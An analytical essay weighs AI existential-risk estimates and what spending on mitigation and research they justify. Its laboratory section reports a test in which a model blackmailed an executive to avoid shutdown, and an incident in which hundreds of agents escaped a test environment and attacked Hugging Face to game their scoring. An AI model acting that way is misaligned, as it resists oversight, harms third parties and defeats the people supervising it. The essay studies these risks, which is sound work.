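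The same respondents' answers about timing are hard to reconcile. In the newest survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an even larger gap in the 2023 survey as an example of how framing changes results. If respondents are this inconsistent about timing, their estimates of extinction risk deserve little confidence.

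Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried. Only 21% of the 111 people surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to systems with very different goals. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them.

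### Experts and trained forecasters

One way to check expert opinion is to ask the same question of people with a proven forecasting record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute did this with 169 people, some of them specialists in particular risks and the rest "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. It later ran a smaller project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Its newest survey ran in May and June 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median expert forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

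| Group | AI outcome by 2100 | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, 2022 | Extinction | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.1% |
| Concerned group in the smaller project | Existential catastrophe | 20% |
| Sceptical group in the smaller project | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% |
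| Experts, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 10% |

In 2022, the domain experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. In the smaller project, which deliberately picked people who disagreed, one group's estimate was 167 times the other's. The two groups spent weeks examining each other's arguments and hardly changed their estimates.

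Estimates of other risks show similar gaps. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament to estimate the danger from advances in biology. The domain experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 143 times the superforecasters' figure. Clancy preferred the superforecasters' forecasts but admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge the arguments himself.

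The forecasting record so far gives no clear reason to prefer the experts or the superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by the middle of 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That gives some reason to suspect that the superforecasters' figures for AI were too low. But the experts were also an unusual group, in that about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has warned about AI for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

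People who are good at forecasting short-term questions may not be good at forecasting catastrophes, and waiting won't reveal who was right. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance by 2100 and another gives it 10%. If it hasn't happened by then, the first will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence will favour the first by only 1.1 to 1.

Some of the alarming figures also describe much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks, and they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if policy continues as usual. But financial losses of $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina caused, were enough to count as catastrophic. Forecasters largely agree about events of this size. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance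 that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%.

Taken at face value, the 2026 medians put AI risk in the same range as climate change. A 10% chance of losing at least a tenth of today's 8.2 billion people means at least 82 million expected deaths by 2100, close to Bressler's 83 million for 4.1 °C of warming. In the slow scenario, the AI figure is 16 million. The near match between 82 and 83 million is a coincidence, and the AI figure is less reliable. Bressler extrapolated from recorded deaths at known temperatures, whereas the AI figure multiplies a guessed probability by the smallest death toll that the question covered.

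### Laboratory findings and the breach of Hugging Face

Laboratory studies at least examine real systems. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models by giving them control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. In one version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

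An experiment of this kind shows that a model can behave in a certain way, but gives little indication of how often it would do so in ordinary use. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that researchers in both fields relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and were quick to attribute human motives to their subjects.

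In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. The agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. METR's August 2026 report, summarised in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could beat it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

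The breach showed that agents can break out of an environment that a leading developer believed was secure, cooperate in the hundreds, and attack an uninvolved party while pursuing something nobody asked for. Much of this was conjecture before July. The breach also casts doubt on how well companies can supervise their own tests.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could end humanity. The agents were trying to get a better score, and METR's findings don't show any lasting ambition for power. OpenAI had set them a hacking task, so breaking into computers was close to what they were supposed to practise. We also can't estimate how often breakouts happen from one incident without knowing how many similar tests ended without one.

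How much the breach should change anyone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for an AI catastrophe than in one that isn't. If it was twice as likely, someone who had put the risk at 0.12% should now put it at 0.24%, and someone who had put it at 20% should now put it at 33%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than 100, even if they agreed completely about what happened in July.

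### Where evidence is missing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February, five months before the breach. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control on a large scale, but were improving at relevant skills such as working for long periods without help. Experts disagreed widely about how likely the worst outcomes were.

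The review identified several gaps in the evidence:

- Tests before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in use. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.
- Nobody knows how much AI helps people make biological weapons. Legal and ethical limits restrict the experiments that would measure it. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices.
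- AI helps both attackers and defenders in computer security, and it is unclear who gains more.
- There is little evidence on how well safeguards work outside the laboratory.
- Companies hold much of the relevant information and have commercial reasons to keep it private.

METR's work at Anthropic is an example of the last problem. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company studying how much AI speeds up AI development. They concluded in November 2026 that progress there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it could have helped competitors. Without that evidence, readers cannot check METR's calculation.

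The experts also described an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes faster than evidence about it accumulates, governments risk adopting useless rules if they act early and being unprepared if they wait.

### The sceptical case

Much of the case for an AI catastrophe rests on argument. One of the most careful versions is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy. He broke the catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. By 2070:

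1. It becomes possible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically: 65%
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive: 40%
4. Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%
5. This grows until humanity has lost control: 40%
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe: 95%

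Multiplying them gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The product of the six probabilities is sensitive to small disagreements about each one. Lowering each by a quarter reduces the product to 0.9%, and raising each by a quarter, to a maximum of 100%, increases it to 17%. Nobody can measure most of these probabilities, so two reasonable people could easily differ by that much.

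In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a long series on his blog, the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad examines Carlsmith's argument. He mainly criticizes the step from instrumental convergence to disaster. Even if power would be useful to almost any AI system, whatever its goal, it doesn't follow that a system would try to get power, let alone that it would continue until humanity had none. Thorstad thinks the last claim needs its own argument and that Carlsmith provides very little support for it.

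Thorstad applies the same standard to AI as to other risks. His series begins with climate change, where he argues that Ord's estimate is far too high. He also points out that effective altruists give the highest estimates for the risks where outsiders find the evidence hardest to check. Ord gives climate change 1 in 1,000, engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and AI 1 in 10. This pattern could arise because well-understood risks really are smaller, or because evidence brings inflated estimates down. Thorstad suspects the second. Climate research shows that this can happen, since decades of work have made the most extreme values of climate sensitivity harder to defend.

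Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they list three ways to justify a probability. One is a record of similar events, as when an insurer counts how often similar cars have crashed. Another is a reliable theory, as when an astronomer uses the laws of motion to calculate an asteroid's path. Without either, only personal judgement remains, and they think governments should not base costly policies on it. AI has no record of similar events, because no species has built its own successor before, and no theory comparable to the physics of greenhouse gases.

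In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, with enormous effects that take decades to arrive. After a method is invented, someone must turn it into products, and people and organisations must learn to use them. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of language models as the invention and code editors built on them as the product. People then make simple apps, and later software is tailored to each user. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm depends mostly on these later stages, so society has time to notice problems and correct them. They also doubt that anyone would hand great power to a system that had not first proved reliable in less important work.

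The Hugging Face breach is awkward for that account, because the agents did damage during a test, before OpenAI had sold them to anyone, and slow adoption does not protect against accidents inside the laboratory. But outsiders noticed and investigated the breach, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that kind of accident from a normal technology, so the incident is compatible with both views.

### Replies to the sceptics

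*AI is not normal technology*, an online reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, observes that they describe what they consider the median outcome. They could be right about that and still miss the danger, because risk assessment, like the ice-sheet projections, mainly concerns outcomes far worse than the median. The reply names biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about the limits of AI in forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

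Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares doubters with people who deny climate change and attributes their doubts to conflicts of interest, ignorance of the literature and the wrong kind of expertise. The comparison is weak because someone who denies human-caused warming rejects measurements, whereas Thorstad rejects an inference about machines that don't yet exist. Yampolskiy partly concedes this by accepting the milder word "skepticism" for doubts about future systems, on the grounds that the evidence about them is not as strong. Organisations that study AI risk also have a conflict of interest, since they depend on donors who are worried about it.

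Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so his case does not depend on catastrophe being likely. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting innocent people. With AI, wrongly dismissing a real danger could mean losing everything, so Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to set the concern aside. He grants that some critics have relevant expertise, but says they need to ask how sure they are that they haven't made a mistake.

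Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold would damage its seals. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers put the chance closer to 1 in 100. Neither group had large statistical trials to rely on. Price uses this to answer the complaint that estimates of AI risk are subjective. He argues that decisions have to be made with the judgements available, and that doing nothing is also a decision.

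He suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for acceptable risk. Even the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% is 12,000 times higher. But a risk per flight can't be compared directly with a risk per century, and it's unclear what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI.

Price argues that AI risk is different from what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, where someone demands attention by inventing a large enough disaster, because the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny and come from leading scientists. His argument therefore depends on expert judgements like those in the surveys. This is a weakness if the argument needs an estimate of how large the risk is, but much less of one if the judgements only have to show that the chance isn't negligible. Even the sceptical group's estimate was 0.12%, which is higher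 than Ord's estimate for climate change.

### Less money, or more research?

Some people conclude from the thin evidence that AI risk deserves less money, and others that it deserves more research.

People who draw the first conclusion often treat missing evidence as a sign that the danger is small. That is reasonable only when a real danger would have left traces by now and people have looked for them. Charney's estimate has held up, although he made it before the warming was clearly detectable. The AI systems people worry about most do not exist yet, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence that they would be safe.

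Someone can also want less money spent on AI risk without believing the risk is small. Trials have measured how well malaria nets work, so a donor might prefer them to a speculative benefit that could be larger. This preference rests on a value judgment that a proven benefit is worth more than an uncertain one of equal or greater expected size. A donor who accepts that judgment should also be reluctant to fund research on collapsing ice sheets.

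The case for more research needs four premises:

- *The danger is credible.* Otherwise every frightening story would earn a grant. The surveys, the laboratory findings and the July breach are enough for this, although they are not enough to fix a number.
- *Research can improve the evidence in time.* Climate scientists needed four decades to narrow the range for climate sensitivity, and the forecasters who spent weeks on their disagreement hardly narrowed it at all. This premise is the least secure of the four.
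- *Better evidence would change a decision.* If governments or companies would do the same whatever researchers found, the findings would have little practical value. A value-of-information calculation can put a figure on this.
- *Money is what's missing.* It can pay for better experiments, but it can't buy the data that Anthropic removed from METR's report. For that, outsiders need the company's consent or a law.

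None of these premises requires a high probability of catastrophe. Weak evidence is a stronger reason to reject expensive mitigation, such as halting the development of AI, than to reject research, because much more would be lost if the danger turned out not to be real. Narayanan and Kapoor reject policies based on speculative probabilities, but they want governments to pay for research on AI risks and for better monitoring of how people use and misuse AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said AI should develop faster than it does now and 34% said slower, but 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

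## How much spending the risk would justify

The absolute claim that AI risk research is too small for the risk depends on how much lowering that risk is worth. Economists have a standard method for pricing risks to life, and a few have applied it to AI. Their results cover everything that might lower the risk, so the value of research needs a separate calculation.

### Jones's model

American agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million. They infer the figure from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, or from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

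The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model on this figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He first compares AI with COVID-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He admits there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

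In the model, a typical person lives through one period of danger, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person has an income y, spends x on mitigation and consumes the rest, c. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Another dollar of mitigation costs u′(c), the satisfaction that a dollar of consumption would have brought. In return it lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and each unit of risk removed is worth βV. Spending is at its best level when the two are equal:

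u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives Jones's rule:

mitigation ÷ consumption = elasticity of risk × risk × value of remaining life

The elasticity of risk is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

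Jones then puts in values that he considers low. The risk is 1%, and the elasticity is 0.01, so 1% more spending removes one ten-thousandth of the risk:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

For his main results he replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve. At baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, a second year's GDP would eliminate half of what was left of it, and so on. The baseline also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the best level of spending when one assumption changes and the others stay at baseline.

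| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk can be removed | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk can be removed | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
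| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation of equal size also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The risk justifies less spending than in the baseline when mitigation works badly, because extra money buys too little safety. It also justifies less when mitigation works very well, because a smaller sum achieves most of the reduction in risk.

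### When the best amount is zero

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and between zero and 1% in the remaining runs, which made up less than 2% of the total. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

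Zero is the best amount when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates the condition as:

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, 0.5 at baseline. Willingness to pay is the value of eliminating all the removable risk. Jones reduces the value of a life from 180 years of consumption to about 120, because a middle-aged person will have fewer years left to lose after ten years. Removing half of a 1% risk is then worth 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's income. Multiplying effectiveness, the ten years and willingness to pay gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

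In Jones's model, any of three beliefs can make spending not worthwhile. The first is that the risk is very small. With Jones's other values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.24%, and the sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.12%. The second is that spending does little to reduce the risk, so that a year's GDP would eliminate only a tenth of the removable risk. The third is that hardly any of the risk is removable. This means that someone who is sure AI will kill everyone whatever we do should, in this model, spend as little on prevention as someone who sees no risk.

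### How far to trust the result

The elasticity is the model's weakest number. Jones calls 0.01 plausible but offers no data for it, and there may be none, since nobody has observed the risk of extinction fall as spending rose. The bound changes in proportion to the elasticity, from 0.18% at 0.001 to 18% at 0.1. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts two question marks over this step in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (dated 2023, although they discuss the 2025 paper). He also restates the bound in dollars, as 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per person.

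There is also a problem with the arithmetic, because the cost exceeds the benefit. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cost is even higher than the $100,000 that Jones says removing the whole risk would be worth. The same problem appears in slides for an August 2025 talk, where Jones says that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That would cost about $86,000 per person for a benefit of $25,000.

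The March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix up its units of time. It counts ten years of spending on mitigation but only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption divides the product in the zero condition by ten, from 3 to 0.3, so the best amount to spend at baseline is zero. Spending would become worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. Jones's 15.8% would then be the right answer for a risk of 10%, and his 8.3% for a risk of 5%. His simulations would overstate the best amount to spend for the same reason.

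The median AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a risk of 10%, although that question wasn't limited to extinction or to ten years. So for people who accept such estimates, the case for very large spending still holds after the correction, but it doesn't hold at the 1% risk that Jones presents as conservative. The problem doesn't appear in Lashkari's slides or in the other published discussion of the paper, and Jones repeats in the summary of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

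The simple bound also shrinks if $1,000 per person has to cover the whole decade. It comes to $100 per person a year, or about $34 billion a year for the United States, which is roughly 0.1% of GDP. Even this may be too much, because at so small a budget Jones's curve implies an elasticity of about 0.006 rather than 0.01.

### Is extinction worth the sum of the lives lost?

The $10 million figure is based on small, separate risks to individuals. Jones assumes that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests this assumption on asteroids, which can also destroy a city or a civilisation. She estimates that American work on finding and deflecting asteroids lowered the risk to the country's population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years, at a cost she generously puts at $3 billion. For 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected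 lives saved at $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for someone whose risk lies ten years ahead.

With Chevalier's figure, the product in Jones's condition falls from 3 to 0.3 even before any correction for time, and the best amount to spend is again zero. But government spending is a poor measure of what citizens want. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. She suggests that people may struggle to judge whether officials spend enough on very unlikely events, and expects this to be worse for AI, where even the probability is a matter of opinion.

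She also points out that countries can't keep the benefits of preventing extinction to themselves. A government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but a country that makes AI safer protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. The United States and Europe, for example, provide almost all the money for asteroid defence. If America spent heavily on AI safety, other countries could again let it pay, or could develop risky AI faster.

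Other economists doubt the method for different reasons. Colmer, writing about COVID-19, thought such estimates probably understated the benefits of saving lives, and questioned how helpful conventional methods are in such a crisis. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012) show that other ways of adding up people's welfare can rank the same safety measures differently. So the value of a life could be too high or too low for this purpose, and we can't tell which from the asteroid budget alone.

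### Mitigation, research and the pace of AI

Jones's totals include every way of lowering the risk. In his August slides, he mentions slowing down, safety research and concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medicine. Popular versions of the argument often treat the totals as if they were for safety research alone. For example, in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) divides Jones's total for mitigation by about $100 million of AI safety spending in 2024 and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more on AI safety.

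The $100 million was probably too low even then, since Coefficient Giving alone reports committing more than that. More importantly, the division compares a budget for all mitigation with one that is largely for research. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's minimum as 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. World climate finance is 485 times the American climate research budget. At the same ratio, $310 billion of AI mitigation would correspond to about $640 million of AI research, which is within the range that donors and governments are spending this year.

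That proportion for research is probably too low for AI, because researchers are still looking for reliable ways to control advanced AI, whereas engineers already know how to build wind farms. Still, Jones's model does not support the multiple of 3,000, because it does not cover how mitigation money should be divided.

The model also treats AI development as fixed. Income grows at the same rate whatever the person spends on safety, and the person chooses only how much income to give up. Lashkari observes that most of the measures proposed by Bengio and colleagues would affect AI development, so they would also delay or prevent some of AI's benefits. He puts AI investment at about 1% of American GDP, and American spending on climate mitigation at 0.6 to 1.2%.

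In a 2024 paper, Jones had studied the opposite choice, which is how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Under one common assumption, they should accept a 33% chance that everyone dies. If the benefit falls faster, they should accept 2% or less, but even then they should accept about 25% if AI also halved death rates from disease. Readers who find those answers absurd have some reason to be wary of the 2025 model, which is based on the same kind of reasoning about the value of life.

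### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument

Jones's model gives an ideal budget. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask the easier question of whether a particular set of measures is worth its cost. They are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that we should be especially concerned about the distant future, but they think governments should not rely on it. If the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then even a tiny reduction in the risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, and voters would never accept that.

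In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify more spending on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, they calculate a combined risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

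They then cost a set of measures against all three dangers at less than $400 billion over the decade, and judge that these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
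3. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and the benefit to them alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions very cautious. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If they also assume a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

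They acknowledge that the reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. To defend it, they imagine a large number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. The programme breaks even at about one in 1,600, so the cautious version has little room for error. The result also depends on the dollar value placed on a life. At $100,000 per healthy year of life, an alternative they consider, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a figure often cited for medical treatments, the benefit would be half that, and the programme as a whole would cost more than it is worth.

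The main difficulty in applying Shulman and Thornley's total to AI is that very little of the money is for AI. Their items add up to $319.6 billion, nearly all of it for biological threats, including $122 billion to monitor water and wastewater for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, or $1 billion a year, while donors alone are expected to give up to $1.85 billion in 2026. At the time of writing, they put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, so by their own costing most of the gap they identified has since closed.

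But $10 billion was a guess at what the work might cost, and the work could be worth more. On their most cautious assumptions, each hundredth of a percentage point off the decade's risk is worth about $65 billion to the United States. Spending $10 billion on AI would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that decade by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks AI safety work is mostly useless might still support the spending at those odds.

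A measure can pass the test and still not be worth funding. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, build on their earlier finding that decisions about separate catastrophes affect one another. Preventing one large catastrophe costs enough to make society poorer, which changes how much it should pay to prevent the next. If five measures each pass the test on their own, it may be best to take only three. This matters less for the AI item, which is small, than for a budget as large as Jones's.

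A commenter on the post about Jones's paper raised a different objection. Some charities save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times cheaper than $10 million, so a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should expect AI safety work to do much more than pass an American cost-benefit test. The post's author replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who use the standard values and count only their own citizens. That is a fair description of Jones's argument, which therefore supports the absolute claim for governments but not the marginal claim for donors.

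Shulman and Thornley may also exaggerate how extreme longtermist policies have to be. Someone can believe that future people matter as much as present ones and still think that governments may demand only so much of their citizens. Ord's long-term target for spending on all existential risks was only 1% of world output. Shulman and Thornley do leave some room for concern about the future. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year for refuges where people could survive a catastrophe, governments could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

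### What research is worth

Research lowers a risk only if people use it. Part of its worth is therefore the value of information, which is how much better a decision is likely to turn out because of the research.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a danger that would cause a loss of 100. A precaution costs 5 and removes 80% of the loss. The decision-maker has two options:

- Do nothing. The expected cost is 10% × 100 = 10.
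- Take the precaution. The expected cost is 5 + 10% × 20 = 7.

Without research, the better choice is to take the precaution, at an expected cost of 7. Suppose research would reveal for certain whether the danger is real. In the 10% of cases where it is, the decision-maker takes the precaution, at a total cost of 5 + 20 = 25. In the other 90%, the cost is zero. The expected cost falls to 10% × 25 = 2.5, so the research is worth up to 7 − 2.5 = 4.5.

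If the chance of the danger is only 1%, the precaution isn't worth taking without research, because it costs 5 and avoids an expected loss of less than 1. The expected cost of doing nothing is 1. Research that gave perfect foresight would reduce this to 1% × 25 = 0.25, because the precaution would be taken only if the danger was real. The research is therefore worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

| Chance that the danger is real | Expected cost without research | With perfect foresight | Most that research is worth |
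|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6.25% | 6.25 | 1.56 | 4.69 |
| 10% | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 23 | 22.5 | 0.5 |

Research is worth most when the risk is 6.25%, because the two options then cost the same and the decision-maker has no reason to prefer either. At 90% it is worth little, since the precaution is almost certainly right. People who are sure that AI will be catastrophic should therefore care less about measuring the risk than people who are undecided, and should prefer to spend money on precautions.

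Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If the loss of 100 in the example is an AI disaster of that size, one unit is $160 billion. Perfect foresight would then be worth up to $720 billion at a 10% chance of disaster, $120 billion at 1% and $12 billion at 0.1%. Even the last figure is six times the highest estimate of what donors and governments are giving to AI risk research this year.

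These are upper limits, because real research is never perfect. Suppose the initial probability of danger is 10%, and a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. The study will indicate danger in 26% of cases. In those cases, the probability that the danger is real rises to 31%, and the precaution is worth taking. If the study indicates no danger, the probability falls to 2.7%, and the precaution isn't worth taking. With the study, the expected cost is 4.9, so the study is worth 2.1, less than half the value of perfect foresight.

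A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. Even when it finds nothing, the probability of danger only falls to 6.9%, still above the 6.25% threshold for acting, so the decision-maker takes the precaution whatever the result. Someone who starts at 1% would act on an alarm only if the study were right at least 87% of the time. Much of the evidence about AI so far is unreliable, and more evidence of the same quality may not be able to change what anyone does, even if it is interesting.

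Research that arrives after a decision has no value for it. If the research has an even chance of arriving in time, its value halves, from 4.5 to 2.25. People could wait for the research, but they would bear the risk in the meantime. Lashkari criticizes Jones's model for leaving out that people decide how fast to adopt AI while they are still learning how dangerous it is. A model that included this learning could favour slower initial adoption or more early spending on research.

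Researchers can also invent better precautions, a benefit that this example's value of information leaves out. If they found one that removed 95% of the loss for the same cost of 5, the expected cost at a 10% chance would fall from 7 to 5.5, without anyone learning more about how likely the danger was. Much technical AI safety research is meant to produce better precautions of this kind. At a 1% chance, the new precaution would still cost too much to be worth using, so a sceptic who accepted that figure would gain more from research that made precautions cheaper.

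### The value of better climate observations

Climate researchers have valued their own measurements in this way. In *Value of information for climate observing systems* (2014), Roger Cooke, Bruce Wielicki and colleagues estimated the value of CLARREO, a set of very accurate satellite instruments that NASA had proposed. They assumed that the world continues with its usual emissions until scientists are confident that a measured trend has passed a critical level, and then switches to lower emissions. Natural variation and instrument errors hide the trend, so better instruments would give scientists that confidence years earlier. The researchers then used an economic model to estimate how much damage the earlier switch would avoid.

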